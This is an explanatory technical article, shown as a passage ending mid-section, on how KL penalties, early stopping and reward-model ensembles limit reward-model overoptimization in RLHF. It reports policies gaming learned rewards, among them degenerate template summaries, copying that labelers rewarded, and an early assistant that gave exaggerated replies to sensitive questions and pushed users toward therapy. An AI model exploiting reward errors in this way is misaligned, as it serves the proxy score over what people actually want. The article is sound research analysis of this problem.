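# KL penalties, early stopping and other divergences as limits on reward-model overoptimization

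## Learned rewards and two ways to limit optimization, up to 2022

Reward-model overoptimization can occur when developers train a language model to score well on a learned measure of quality. At first the score and the quality rise together, but past some point the score keeps rising while the quality stalls and then falls. Developers mostly guard against this by stopping training early or by subtracting from the score a penalty for moving away from the starting model, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Researchers have also proposed replacing KL with other measures of distance between distributions, such as the chi-squared divergence.

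Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turns a model that only continues text into one that writes good summaries or helpful answers. The *policy* is the language model being trained, viewed as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The *reference policy* is the same model before this training. The *proxy reward* is the learned score, and the *gold reward* is whatever the experimenter treats as the truth, such as human ratings. *Overoptimization* occurs when further training raises the proxy reward while the gold reward stalls or falls.

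### From preference pairs to a reward model

People are poor at grading text on an absolute scale. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, found that labelers could not give consistent fine-grained scores, so the team had them pick the best of four texts. In most later work, labelers choose between two.

A reward model is usually a language model with a new output layer that produces one number, r(x, y), for a prompt x and a response y. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons, ties these numbers to human choices:

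P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

If response A scores one point above response B, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 73%, and with a two-point gap it is 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the labelers' choices as probable as possible, by minimizing the average of −log P(chosen response preferred to rejected response). The formula depends only on differences between scores, so the zero point is arbitrary. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, shifted their scores so that human-written summaries averaged zero.

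The resulting reward model is imprecise. Stiennon and colleagues' labelers agreed with each other on only 72% of the training comparisons, so the model could fit a lot of noise. When the researchers compared the title of a Reddit post with the same title repeated twice, their larger reward model (6.7 billion parameters) gave the repeated title the higher score about 42% of the time. An error like this does little harm while the reward model only ranks ordinary summaries, but it matters once an optimizer searches for high scores.

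### How PPO optimizes against it

The usual optimizer in this period was proximal policy optimization (PPO). The policy generates responses to a batch of prompts, and the reward model scores each one. Another network, the value function, predicts the score. The update makes the tokens (words or word pieces) of better-than-expected responses more probable and those of worse-than-expected responses less probable. The policy then generates a new batch. Stiennon and colleagues ran a million responses through this loop, using batches of 512 for their smaller model, which comes to about 2,000 rounds.

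The "proximal" in PPO refers to a limit on each update. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) used a setting of 0.2, which means an update gains nothing by moving a probability more than 20% from its value when the policy generated the batch. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes this part of PPO as a step-wise form of KL regularization. It is easy to confuse with the KL penalty, but it compares the policy with a recent version of itself, so two thousand small updates can still move the policy very far from the reference policy.

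### KL divergence

To measure that longer distance, take a response y and divide its probability under the policy π by its probability under the reference policy π_ref. This is the density ratio. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of the density ratio over the policy's own responses:

KL(π‖π_ref) = average over y from π of log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

Suppose a prompt has two possible responses. The reference policy gives each a probability of 0.5, and training moves the policy to 0.9 and 0.1. The density ratios are 1.8 and 0.2, and their natural logarithms are 0.588 and −1.609. Weighting these by the policy's probabilities gives a KL divergence of 0.9 × 0.588 − 0.1 × 1.609 = 0.368 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. The order of the distributions matters, since swapping them gives 0.511 nats, and RLHF puts the policy first.

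For text, the log ratio of a response is the sum of the log ratios of its tokens, so long responses can have large log ratios. Responses that the policy rarely produces add little to the KL divergence, even when their density ratio is large. For example, a response with a probability of 1% under the policy and 0.001% under the reference policy has a density ratio of 1,000 but adds only about 0.07 nats.

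### The penalized objective and its solution

The standard objective subtracts KL from the proxy reward, with a coefficient β that sets the strength of the penalty:

J(π) = average proxy reward − β × KL(π‖π_ref)

In practice developers subtract β log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] from the reward of each sampled response, which comes to the same thing on average. The objective has an exact solution. Define

π_β(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

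where Z(x) is the sum of the numerators over all responses, so that the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r = β log(π_β/π_ref) + β log Z. Put this in place of r in the objective, and for a given prompt everything collapses to

J(π) = β log Z(x) − β × KL(π‖π_β)

The first term does not depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when its two distributions are the same, so the best policy is π_β, which is the reference policy with each response reweighted by exp(reward/β). Ziegler and colleagues used this form in 2019, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a short, similar proof. The KL in the last formula measures distance from the target π_β, and *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) warns against confusing it with the penalty, which measures distance from the reference policy. DPO, the method of *Direct Preference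 Optimization* (2023), starts from the same relation solved for the reward and trains on preference pairs without a separate reward model.

A made-up prompt with three responses illustrates the solution. The reference policy gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and their proxy rewards are 0, 1 and 2.

| β | Probabilities under the best policy | Average proxy reward | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
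| very large | 0.50, 0.40, 0.10 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.35, 0.46, 0.19 | 0.84 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 0.21, 0.47, 0.32 | 1.10 | 0.26 |
| 0.5 | 0.06, 0.33, 0.61 | 1.56 | 0.92 |
| near zero | 0, 0, 1 | 2.00 | 2.30 |

If the proxy reward is true quality plus an error, exp(r/β) splits into a factor for quality and a factor for error, so the optimum amplifies both alike. Stiennon and colleagues used β = 0.05 in their main runs. At that value, one extra point of reward multiplies a response's odds against another response by e^20, or nearly 500 million.

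How close a training run comes to its optimum depends on how long it lasts. Ziegler and colleagues checked this using a known reward function, a sentiment classifier. They estimated the best achievable reward at each KL by sampling many continuations from the reference policy and reweighting them by exp(r/β), then compared PPO's results with the estimate. After two million training samples, the length of their main experiments, PPO still fell well short, and more training closed most of the gap. So the length of training was already limiting optimization alongside the KL penalty.

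### Why a penalty and a budget come to the same thing

Instead of penalizing KL, a developer could set a hard KL budget and maximize proxy reward while keeping KL at or below some number K. The best policy under the penalty for a given β is also the best policy under a budget equal to its own KL. If another policy had higher proxy reward and no more KL, its penalty would be no larger, so it would also score higher on the penalized objective, which contradicts the first policy being the best.

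As β falls from very large values towards zero, the KL of the solution climbs from zero to that of a policy which gives only top-scoring responses. Every budget in that range has its matching β. In the table, the last two columns trace the curve that both methods share, and its slope at any point is β, the extra proxy reward that one more nat would buy. Since the policies along the curve are identical, so is their gold reward. At the ideal optimum it cannot matter which limit the developer chose. (This holds for a budget on the average KL over prompts. A separate cap for each prompt would need a separate β for each.)

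Early stopping has no such guarantee, because the policy's path during training need not follow the ideal curve. Different methods can reach the same reward with very different amounts of KL. Stiennon and colleagues compared PPO with best-of-N sampling, which draws N responses from the starting model and keeps the one with the highest score. The KL of best-of-N from the starting model is log N − (N−1)/N, which is only 5.2 nats even for N = 512. At equal average proxy reward, human labelers judged the two methods' summaries to be of similar quality, but the PPO policies had a higher KL from the starting model. KL therefore reveals little about quality unless the method that produced the policy is also known.

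A given β also does not determine the KL of a real run. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL values. For some experiments they therefore adjusted β during training by at most 2% per step, raising it when KL was above a target and lowering it when KL was below, which made the penalty work as a KL budget. They aimed for 10 nats when training for positive sentiment and 6 for vivid description.

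### What the penalty is for

Papers of this period gave several reasons for the KL term, often in one sentence, and the reasons do not stand or fall together. Two of them come straight out of the definition, because KL splits into two parts:

KL(π‖π_ref) = −(entropy of π) − average over y from π of log π_ref(y|x)

Entropy measures how widely a policy spreads its probability over different responses, so subtracting β × KL rewards variety. Stiennon and colleagues wanted this so that the policy would keep exploring and not collapse onto one kind of answer. The other part of the penalty rewards text to which the reference policy assigns high probability, which is usually fluent and on topic. In the style tasks of Ziegler and colleagues, labelers judged only whether a continuation was happy or vivid, so the penalty had to keep it coherent.

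The remaining reason for the penalty, which concerns overoptimization, is to keep the policy where the reward model is accurate. KL is only a proxy for this, because it measures how far the policy's responses are from the reference policy's, not from the responses that labelers compared. The two distances are nearly the same in the simplest design of Ziegler and colleagues, where all the compared texts came from the starting model. They can differ much more in other designs. Bai and colleagues collected almost all of their comparisons from models with 52 billion parameters, then trained policies with as few as 13 million. A policy that small has a KL of zero at the start of training, but its responses are already unlike anything the reward model has learned from. The penalty may well preserve fluency and variety and still do little to keep the policy where the reward model is accurate, so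 evidence for one benefit is not evidence for the others.

### Where the penalty came from

The KL penalty is older than learned reward models for text. In *Sequence Tutor* (2016), Jaques, Gu and colleagues started from a model trained to imitate sequences and maximized E[r]/c − KL, where c corresponds to β. They took the idea from KL control, a branch of control theory in which an agent seeks reward while staying near a prior policy. In the music experiments from this line of work, the reward came from rules of music theory, so the imitation model supplied what the rules left out. Jaques and others later applied KL control to dialogue, with rewards inferred from human reactions.

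Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the KL penalty to RLHF, using a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. With 5,000 human comparisons, labelers preferred the trained model's continuations to the original's in 88% of cases for sentiment and 86% for descriptiveness. After 60,000 labels, the summarization policy had largely learned to copy, taking whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news articles. Labelers still preferred its output to the human-written summaries 96% of the time on Reddit posts. The researchers suspected that labelers were checking for copying as a quick test of accuracy. No limit on KL addresses this problem, because the human ratings themselves did not match what the researchers wanted, which is a reason for some caution wherever human ratings serve as the gold reward.

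### Human ratings against the strength of the penalty

Stiennon and colleagues demonstrated overoptimization in language models. They trained policies to summarize Reddit posts, using an earlier version of their reward model (1.3 billion parameters) and a range of values of β. Labelers then compared each policy's summaries with human-written ones. The summaries improved under light optimization. With more optimization, labelers preferred them less often than the reward model predicted, and under the heaviest optimization the reward model's scores became anti-correlated with human preference.

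Small changes in β led to large changes in the policy's KL divergence. Three of the policies the group trained against this reward model, with β at 0.10, 0.07 and 0.05, ended at 3.8, 9.4 and 19.0 nats, so halving β multiplied the KL by five.

Samples from a policy at 250 nats, or about five nats per token for summaries of at most roughly 48 tokens, show the effects of extreme optimization. The summaries still give the gist of the post, but nearly all follow one template in which someone "stubbornly postponees" something, followed by three question marks and a plea such as "pls halp". Fluency, variety and accuracy all declined together. The reward model still scored these summaries highly because no labeler had corrected it on text like this.

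Overoptimization also occurred with ROUGE, an older automatic metric that counts word overlap with a reference summary. When the group optimized ROUGE using best-of-N with N up to 2,048, summary quality peaked earlier and at a much lower level than with any of the reward models. The final 1.3-billion-parameter policy, trained on the learned reward with the KL penalty the group chose, ended 18 nats from its starting point. It beat the human-written summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a purely supervised model ten times its size.

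The sweep varied only β, by design, so a weaker penalty always went with a larger KL. It shows that a policy can be optimized too far, but it cannot show whether a policy held at 10 nats by a penalty is any better than one trained without a penalty and stopped at 10 nats.

### Reward and the square root of KL

Bai and colleagues at Anthropic trained dialogue assistants to be helpful and harmless, using models of seven sizes from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. They kept the KL penalty but set its coefficient to 0.001. Since KL usually stayed below 100 nats, the penalty was usually less than 0.1 reward points, and a difference of 0.1 points moves a predicted preference only from 50% to 52.5%. They wrote that the penalty "might actually be wholly unnecessary", and in effect they limited optimization by deciding when to stop training.

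To find out how far training could safely go, Bai and colleagues split their comparisons in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They then trained policies against one model and used the other as a check. The two models' scores agreed closely up to about 150,000 training samples. Beyond that, the model used in training gave higher scores than the other, a sign that the policy had begun to exploit its errors. Larger reward models were more robust than smaller ones. Bai and colleagues called the test inconclusive because two models trained on halves of one dataset may share errors, and a policy that exploits a shared error scores well on both.

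In the same runs, they found that reward rose roughly linearly with the square root of KL for much of training, and that policies of different sizes gave nearly parallel lines when they shared the same reward models. They attribute this to how reward and KL respond to small changes in the policy. Reward changes in proportion to the size of the change, because the starting model was not already at a peak of reward. Since KL starts at its minimum of zero, it grows with the square of the change, so reward grows with the square root of KL.

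The exponential solution gives the slope as well. When β is large, the gain in average reward is about V/β and the KL is about V/(2β²), where V is the variance of the proxy reward over the reference policy's responses. Eliminating β leaves

gain in reward ≈ √(2 × V × KL)

In the three-response example, V is 0.44. The formula predicts a gain of 0.23 at β = 2, where the true gain is 0.24. Even at β = 0.5, it predicts 0.90 and the true gain is 0.96. Each additional unit of gain requires more KL than the one before.

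Bai and colleagues hoped to use the line to predict how far a policy must move to reach a given reward, and guessed that it might be an upper bound on reward at each KL. But the line describes reward-model scores, so it doesn't show where quality as judged by humans starts to fall.

The researchers had crowdworkers compare snapshots of their final models taken during training. The models improved a good deal, but by less than the reward model predicted. Overoptimization explains only part of this gap. A significant share came from a difference in setting, because the models wrote whole conversations in the human test, whereas the reward model had scored single replies at the end of conversations written by other models. A clearer case of overoptimization came earlier in the project, when many policies gave the same exaggerated reply to any sensitive question and urged users who showed even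 slight distress to seek therapy. The researchers attributed this to too much optimization for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness. They reduced the problem by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts, without changing the KL penalty.

### What researchers believed by mid-2022, and what labels cost

By then, RLHF researchers generally accepted that a policy could overoptimize a reward model, and they usually measured how far a run had gone by its KL from the starting model. They agreed less about the KL penalty itself. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak et al., 2022) argues that the penalty has a principled basis and is not an ad hoc patch. In this view, the reference policy is a prior belief about good text, the reward is evidence, and π_β is the updated belief, so a strong penalty means a modest update. But the argument assumes that the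 reward is sound evidence, and that assumption fails in overoptimization. Bai and colleagues used almost no KL penalty and still trained good assistants. They relied more on collecting fresh comparisons from the newest policies about once a week and retraining the reward model on them.

Nobody had directly compared the KL penalty with early stopping, largely because human labels were expensive. A single run of the larger summarization model took about 320 GPU-days, and its training data took thousands of labeler hours. Ziegler and colleagues conceded that one of their comparisons might be largely noise, because repeating runs with humans in the loop was expensive. A fair comparison would need several values of the penalty coefficient β, many checkpoints from each run and a few random seeds. Five values, ten checkpoints and three seeds would produce 150 policies. Detecting a difference of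 five percentage points in win rate between any two policies, at two standard errors, would take about 800 human comparisons per policy, or 120,000 in total. The entire dataset that Stiennon and colleagues released contained 64,832 comparisons. Later in 2022, researchers avoided this expense by using a larger, fixed reward model in place of human labelers.

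## The 2022 experiment that compared the penalty with early stopping

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided the cost of human labels by using a large reward model as the labeler. They treated its scores, the gold reward, as the truth and trained smaller reward models on comparisons it labeled. The smaller models' scores served as the proxy reward. Measuring the gold reward took only computation, so the researchers could track it throughout a training run and repeat the run with different KL penalties. They found that a penalty raised the proxy reward at a given KL but made no measurable difference to the gold reward, so its effect on quality was much like that of stopping early.

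### A reward model in place of people

The gold reward model had 6 billion parameters and came from InstructGPT, OpenAI's project to make GPT-3 follow instructions. The policies were also GPT-3 models, most with 1.2 billion parameters. The researchers first fine-tuned them on human-written demonstrations. The prompts covered a wide range of everyday instructions.

Each comparison consisted of two responses from the policy to the same prompt, and the one the gold model scored higher was always labeled as preferred. The researchers generated 100,000 comparisons, held out 10,000 for testing, and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They dropped two even smaller models that did little better than chance. The labels had none of the random disagreement found among human labelers, so the proxies' errors came from their limited size and data and from the way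 they generalized.

After the experiments, the group shifted every reward model's scores so that the initial policy averaged zero, and rescaled the gold scores to a variance of one. A gold reward of 1 is therefore one standard deviation above the initial policy's average.

Gao and colleagues optimized against the proxies with PPO and with best-of-n sampling. They set the KL penalty to zero in all PPO runs except those that tested the penalty. One best-of-n example used the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" and a 12-million-parameter proxy. The best of 10 responses was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a sentence about a tornado picking up sharp debris, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. But the best of 30,000, about a pothole, had a gold score of 0.55. Gold scores on a single prompt are erratic, and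 the clean curves appear only in averages over many prompts.

### Two formulas for gold reward

Bai and colleagues had found that reward grows roughly with the square root of KL, so Gao and colleagues defined d = √KL and looked for formulas in d. They called the fitted constants α and β, which are written here as a and b because β already stands for the strength of the penalty.

Best-of-n: gold reward = d × (a − b × d)

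Reinforcement learning: gold reward = d × (a − b × log d)

Each method has its own values of a and b. In both formulas, a sets how much gold reward the policy gains per unit of d, and b sets how quickly that gain shrinks and turns into a loss.

The researchers tried many formulas and kept those that fitted, so a good fit to the same data is only weak evidence for them. The evidence is stronger for the best-of-n formula, which they chose using data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats) and which still predicted the gold reward well when they then ran best-of-n up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats). For reinforcement learning, they fitted the curve to low KL values and compared it with higher ones, but they had already seen the higher values when they chose the formula. The reinforcement learning formula also has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it cannot hold at the very start of training. Replacing log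 d with log(1 + d) would fix the slope, but that version extrapolated much worse.

The reinforcement-learning formula has its peak where its derivative is zero:

a − b × log d − b = 0

so log d = a/b − 1, and

d at the peak = exp(a/b − 1)

Substituting this into the formula gives a peak gold reward of b × exp(a/b − 1). If a = 1 and b = 0.4 (illustrative values, not fitted ones), then d at the peak is exp(1.5) = 4.48, the KL is 4.48² = 20.1 nats, and the gold reward is 1.79.

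| KL (nats) | Gold reward for a = 1, b = 0.4 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 1.52 |
| 10 | 1.71 |
| 20 | 1.79 |
| 40 | 1.66 |
| 80 | 1.11 |
| 148 | 0.01 |

The gain has a broad peak. Stopping at half the ideal KL loses 5% of the maximum gain, and stopping at double loses 7%. By 148 nats, the policy performs no better than it did at the start.

For best-of-n, the derivative a − 2bd is zero at d = a/(2b), and the peak gold reward is a²/(4b). (A caption in the paper gives a/(2b) as the maximum score, but that is the position of the peak.)

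When the researchers varied the size of the proxy, the coefficient a stayed nearly constant for reinforcement learning, while b fell smoothly as the proxy grew. Because b appears in an exponent, a small change in it moves the peak a long way. In the example, lowering b from 0.4 to 0.3 moves the peak from 20 nats to 106. A KL budget that suits one reward model may therefore be far too tight or too loose for another.

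The size of the policy mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter policy started from a higher gold reward than the 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from training, but both peaked at almost the same KL and had almost the same gap between proxy and gold reward. Results from only two sizes are weak evidence for a general rule. More comparison data generally raised the gold reward, but a and b did not change with it in a clear pattern. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) try to address this in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the reinforcement-learning formula to methods that have no separate reward model.

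Gao and colleagues also used the formula to estimate the benefit of retraining the reward model during a run, as Bai and colleagues had done about once a week. Suppose that training consists of k rounds, each covering a distance d/k against a fresh reward model with the same a and b, and that the distances add up. The total gold reward is then

d × (a − b × log d + b × log k)

which is b × d × log k more than a single round would give. At the peak in the example, four rounds would raise the gold reward from 1.79 to 4.28. This is a calculation under generous assumptions, and the researchers expected it to fail once the rounds became short enough.

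### Why noise alone cannot make quality fall

The formulas describe the decline in gold reward but do not explain it. Noise in the proxy does not produce a decline by itself, although it does make optimization favor responses that the proxy happens to overrate. Gao and colleagues call this effect regressional Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

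Suppose that under the reference policy the gold reward g follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The proxy reward is g + z, where the error z has the same distribution and is independent of g. The best policy under a KL penalty reweights responses by exp((g + z)/β), which splits into exp(g/β) × exp(z/β). Multiplying a normal density of variance 1 by exp(g/β) and rescaling it moves its mean from 0 to 1/β and leaves its variance unchanged. The average gold reward and the average error therefore both rise by 1/β. Each shift adds 1/(2β²) nats, so the KL is 1/β², and

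gain in gold reward = √KL

gain in proxy reward = 2 × √KL

At 8 nats of KL, the gold reward has risen by 2.83 and the proxy reward by 5.66. At 32 nats, the gains are 5.66 and 11.31. The proxy gain is always twice the gold gain, and some of the KL is wasted, since optimizing a noiseless proxy to 8 nats would have raised the gold reward by 4.00. But the gold reward never declines, however far the optimization goes.

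The proxy gain in this example is the largest possible at a KL of 8 nats. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proved that when high scores are no more common under the reference policy than in a normal distribution of variance σ², no policy can gain more than √(2 × σ² × KL). The proxy here has a variance of 2, so the limit is 5.66.

Gao and colleagues also proved that the average gold reward among responses with a given proxy score rises with that score. The rate is the gold variance divided by the total variance, which is one half in the example. Their proof assumes that gold reward is normally distributed and that the noise is independent of it. The noise must also be either normal or confined to a narrow range, and the result is only approximate for the narrow range. Since their own curves went down, the errors either had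 a different distribution or depended on quality. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) confirms that the distribution matters. Loosening the penalty keeps raising true quality if extreme errors are rare enough, but this is not guaranteed when they are common.

The researchers attributed overoptimization mainly to extremal Goodhart, in which the reward model scores responses unlike those it was trained on. In their example, longer answers are always better in the training data, so the reward model learns that longer is better without limit.

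A small change to the normal example turns this into a decline. Let z now be length, measured in standard deviations from the average, and let the gold reward be g + z − 0.2z², so that some extra length helps and a lot of it hurts. A reward model that can only draw a straight line through length, fitted by least squares to the reference policy's responses, gives g + z plus a constant. The policy moves exactly as before, with g and z both shifting by d, but the gold reward now changes by

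2d − 0.2d² = d × (2 − 0.2 × d)

This is the best-of-n formula with a = 2 and b = 0.2, although the policy here is the optimum under a KL penalty. The gain in gold reward peaks at 5 at 25 nats, then falls to zero at 100 nats. Over the same range, the proxy gain rises from 10 to 20. A limit on KL makes sense when, as here, the error is harmless among the reference policy's own responses and grows with distance from that policy.

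Gao and colleagues suggested reading the two constants in the same way, with the constant a reflecting the loss to noise and b reflecting the failures on unfamiliar responses. A reader of Gao's forum post about the paper doubted that the two effects separate so neatly. Gao and colleagues replied that a simple kind of noise can be cleanly separated, but agreed that the remaining effects are hard to tell apart.

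### The penalty runs

To test the KL penalty, Gao and colleagues fixed the policy and the proxy reward model at 1.2 billion parameters each and repeated the PPO run with different values of β. If the penalty protects quality, a penalized policy should have a higher gold reward than an unpenalized one at the same KL. Plotting gold reward against KL allows this comparison and removes the advantage a penalized policy has just from staying closer to the initial policy.

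The penalty clearly affected how far the policy moved. Without it, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d, the square root of KL, grew roughly in proportion to the steps, and the horizontal axis of the gold-reward curve effectively measured training time. With a strong penalty, KL rose more slowly and then leveled off. This is expected because each extra nat of KL adds less proxy reward than the last, and once it adds less than β, moving further lowers the penalized reward.

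Yet when the researchers plotted gold reward against KL, the curves for the different penalties overlapped. For example, a penalized run that leveled off at 15 nats would have about the same gold reward as the unpenalized run had when it passed 15 nats. The penalty affected how far a run moved along this curve, the gold–KL frontier, but didn't change the curve itself. A developer could have reached any point on it by training without a penalty and keeping the right checkpoint. That would also have been quicker, since runs with a stronger penalty needed many more steps to reach the same KL.

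At the same KL, runs with a stronger penalty had a higher proxy reward but no higher gold reward. The gap between the two was therefore larger, which the researchers gave as their reason for leaving the penalty out of all their other experiments. Tuning β by watching the proxy reward can therefore mislead, because a stronger penalty raises the score at a given KL, and in these runs none of the increase corresponded to better responses as measured by the gold model.

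### How the proxy can gain when quality does not

The theory does not rule this out, because its guarantee covers only the proxy reward. The best policy under a penalty, π_β, has the highest proxy reward of any policy with the same KL or less. It can still be worse than a checkpoint from an unpenalized run, because a gain in proxy reward at a fixed KL can consist of better quality, larger errors, or both.

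A made-up example shows how it can be all error. Suppose that under the reference policy, independent coin flips determine whether a response is accurate, sounds confident, and is laid out as a list. The gold reward is 1 for an accurate response and 0 otherwise. The proxy gives one point for accuracy and another for sounding confident, and ignores the layout. Because the features are independent, the total KL divergence is the sum of the divergences for each feature.

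| Policy | Accurate | Confident | List | KL (nats) | Proxy reward | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Unpenalized run, stopped early | 80% | 70% | 73% | 0.385 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| Best policy under the penalty, β = 0.72 | 80% | 80% | 50% | 0.385 | 1.6 | 0.8 |

The unpenalized run has drifted towards lists, which increased its KL without raising its proxy reward. Training without a penalty does not correct such drift, because the drift does not lower the reward. The penalty does correct it, and the best penalized policy uses the freed KL to sound confident, which still raises the proxy reward. This policy has a higher proxy reward than the unpenalized run at the same KL, but its responses are no more accurate.

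Neither policy comes close to the most accuracy possible for its KL. A policy that moved only towards accuracy would be accurate 90% of the time at 0.368 nats. To find it, the developer would need a better reward model, not a better optimizer or a different β. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) makes the general point that a KL limit restricts how much damage a wrong proxy can do, but the policy still maximizes the wrong thing within that limit.

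The example only shows that the result is possible. If the unpenalized run had reached 75% accuracy at the same KL, the penalty would have improved the gold reward, and the theory does not require the two gold rewards to be equal. Gao and colleagues did not know why their curves coincided. In the forum discussion, they guessed that penalized runs take many more steps to reach a given KL, and that the policy exploits the reward model further during those steps.

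The reader who had asked about it found the result surprising and argued that it must break down for good reward models. If the proxy is nearly the same as the gold reward, a policy with more proxy reward at the same KL must also have more gold reward. The argument is right that the gap between proxy and gold reward must vanish as the two converge. The authors thought the extra proxy reward might instead disappear once reward models are good enough. Either outcome would close the gap, but the penalty would become useful only if gold reward increased. The experiment used a single proxy size, about a fifth of the gold model's, so it cannot show which outcome would occur.

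### Limits of the comparison

The comparison is based on curves that overlap in a plot. Another reader asked whether the authors had quantified the equivalence and whether penalized and early-stopped policies at the same KL were similar. The authors answered that they were only observing the overlap and did not have the second measurement available. The policies were not the same, since their proxy rewards differed. Two policies can be equally far from the reference policy and score equally well on the gold model, yet write quite different responses.

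The gold reward also doesn't cover everything that developers want from a penalty. The gold model scores one response at a time, so it cannot detect a policy that gives nearly the same answer every time. According to the paper, entropy, the measure of variety that forms part of KL, typically falls roughly linearly over training, but the paper has no plot of gold reward against entropy. A penalty might preserve variety without raising the gold reward, and this experiment would not have detected that benefit.

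The runs without a KL penalty still used PPO's clipping, which limits each policy update, at the same setting of 0.2 that Bai and colleagues had used. Gao and colleagues describe clipping as an implicit penalty on the KL from a recent version of the policy, which also makes the KL from the initial policy grow much more slowly. They therefore compared clipping plus an explicit KL penalty with clipping alone. They said they did not know why the implicit penalty seemed to lead to less overoptimization than the explicit one.

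Keeping PPO's updates small through clipping is not enough to make an unpenalized run safe. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) reports runs that rewarded entropy instead of closeness to the reference policy. With a 2.8-billion-parameter model, clipping ranges as small as 0.0001 did not prevent the updates from growing or the policy from overoptimizing. The 2022 runs used a different objective, the plain reward, so this failure doesn't contradict their results.

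KL is also a doubtful measure for comparing methods, as Stiennon and colleagues had already found with PPO and best-of-n. In the 2022 experiments, PPO needed far more KL than best-of-n both to improve the gold reward and to overoptimize. The difference may be larger than it appears, because the researchers used the usual formula for the KL of best-of-n, which Mroueh shows is in general only an upper bound. When they plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead, the two methods looked much more alike, although PPO began with a larger gap between proxy and gold and reached a higher peak gold reward. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's Law* (2022), an earlier post by two of the same researchers, had noted that "not all nats are equal" and reported that in tasks such as summarization, reinforcement learning typically reached about 10 nats before the true objective began to fall.

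Gao and colleagues explained that a policy can change in ways that increase KL without affecting reward, while a small, well-aimed change can alter its behavior a great deal and add little KL. They considered KL a reliable measure of optimization within one fixed method. But PPO with a penalty and PPO without one may not count as the same method, since the penalty changed how much proxy reward the policy gained per nat of KL. Measuring optimization by proxy reward instead changes the comparison. A penalized run reaches any given proxy score at a lower KL. Before the gold reward peaks, a lower KL means a lower gold reward, so the penalty looks harmful, but after the peak it means a higher gold reward, so the penalty looks helpful. The finding that the penalty makes no difference holds only at equal KL. Comparing at equal KL is right for a developer with a fixed limit on KL, but less obviously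 right for one who watches the proxy score.

The synthetic labels probably made overoptimization look milder than it is. The gold model and the proxies share an architecture and may share errors, and a policy that exploits a shared error raises both scores. In the conference version of the paper, Gao and colleagues added that the method gives only a lower bound on overoptimization, and that it probably underestimates more as the proxy approaches the size of the gold model. The proxy in the penalty experiment was among the larger ones. The gold model is also an imperfect copy of human judgment, and human judgment can miss what people want, as when the labelers in the study by Ziegler and colleagues preferred copied summaries. The experiment leaves out this mismatch between human judgment and what people want, which the forum post says plausibly contains most of the difficulty.

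The authors' main reservation concerned hyperparameters, the settings of the training algorithm. They mostly used PPO's defaults, and they warn in the paper that the penalty result in particular could depend on these settings. In the forum discussion, they said that they had seen the same behavior in other environments but that some other hyperparameters did not produce it, and that they were less confident in this result than in the rest of the paper. How the penalty is applied may also matter. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), periodically replacing the reference policy with the current one gave more gold reward for the same KL divergence than either a fixed penalty or one that weakened on a schedule.

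## Later tests of the KL penalty, from 2023

Gao and colleagues tested the penalty with one algorithm, one proxy reward model and mostly default settings. Their result would be in doubt if a penalized policy had more gold reward than an unpenalized one at the same KL, or if the best checkpoint of a penalized run beat the best checkpoint of an unpenalized run. Few later studies report either comparison. Most include the penalty as a baseline for another method and compare policies at the end of training, when an unpenalized run may be long past its peak gold reward. A penalty can look valuable in such a comparison just because it limited how far the policy moved. These studies give better evidence about what does raise gold reward at a given KL.

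### Ensembles with a small penalty

One approach is to train several reward models and distrust the scores on which they disagree. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested this approach in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, using a setup similar to that of Gao and colleagues. The policy was a 1.4-billion-parameter model from the open Pythia family of language models. The gold reward came from a 7-billion-parameter model trained on human preferences, and most of the proxies had only 44 million parameters. In one version of the data, the researchers flipped a quarter of the gold model's labels to imitate disagreement among human labelers.

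Each ensemble had five reward models trained on the same comparisons. They differed only in the random starting values of the output layer and the order of the training data. The researchers combined the five scores by taking the mean, taking the lowest score (worst-case optimization), or subtracting a multiple of the variance from the mean (uncertainty-weighted optimization).

Suppose the five models score response A at 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 3.0, and all score response B at 1.2. A has the higher mean, 1.4 against 1.2, because one model overrates it. B ranks higher by lowest score, 1.2 against 0.9, and also by the mean minus half the variance, 1.2 against 1.08.

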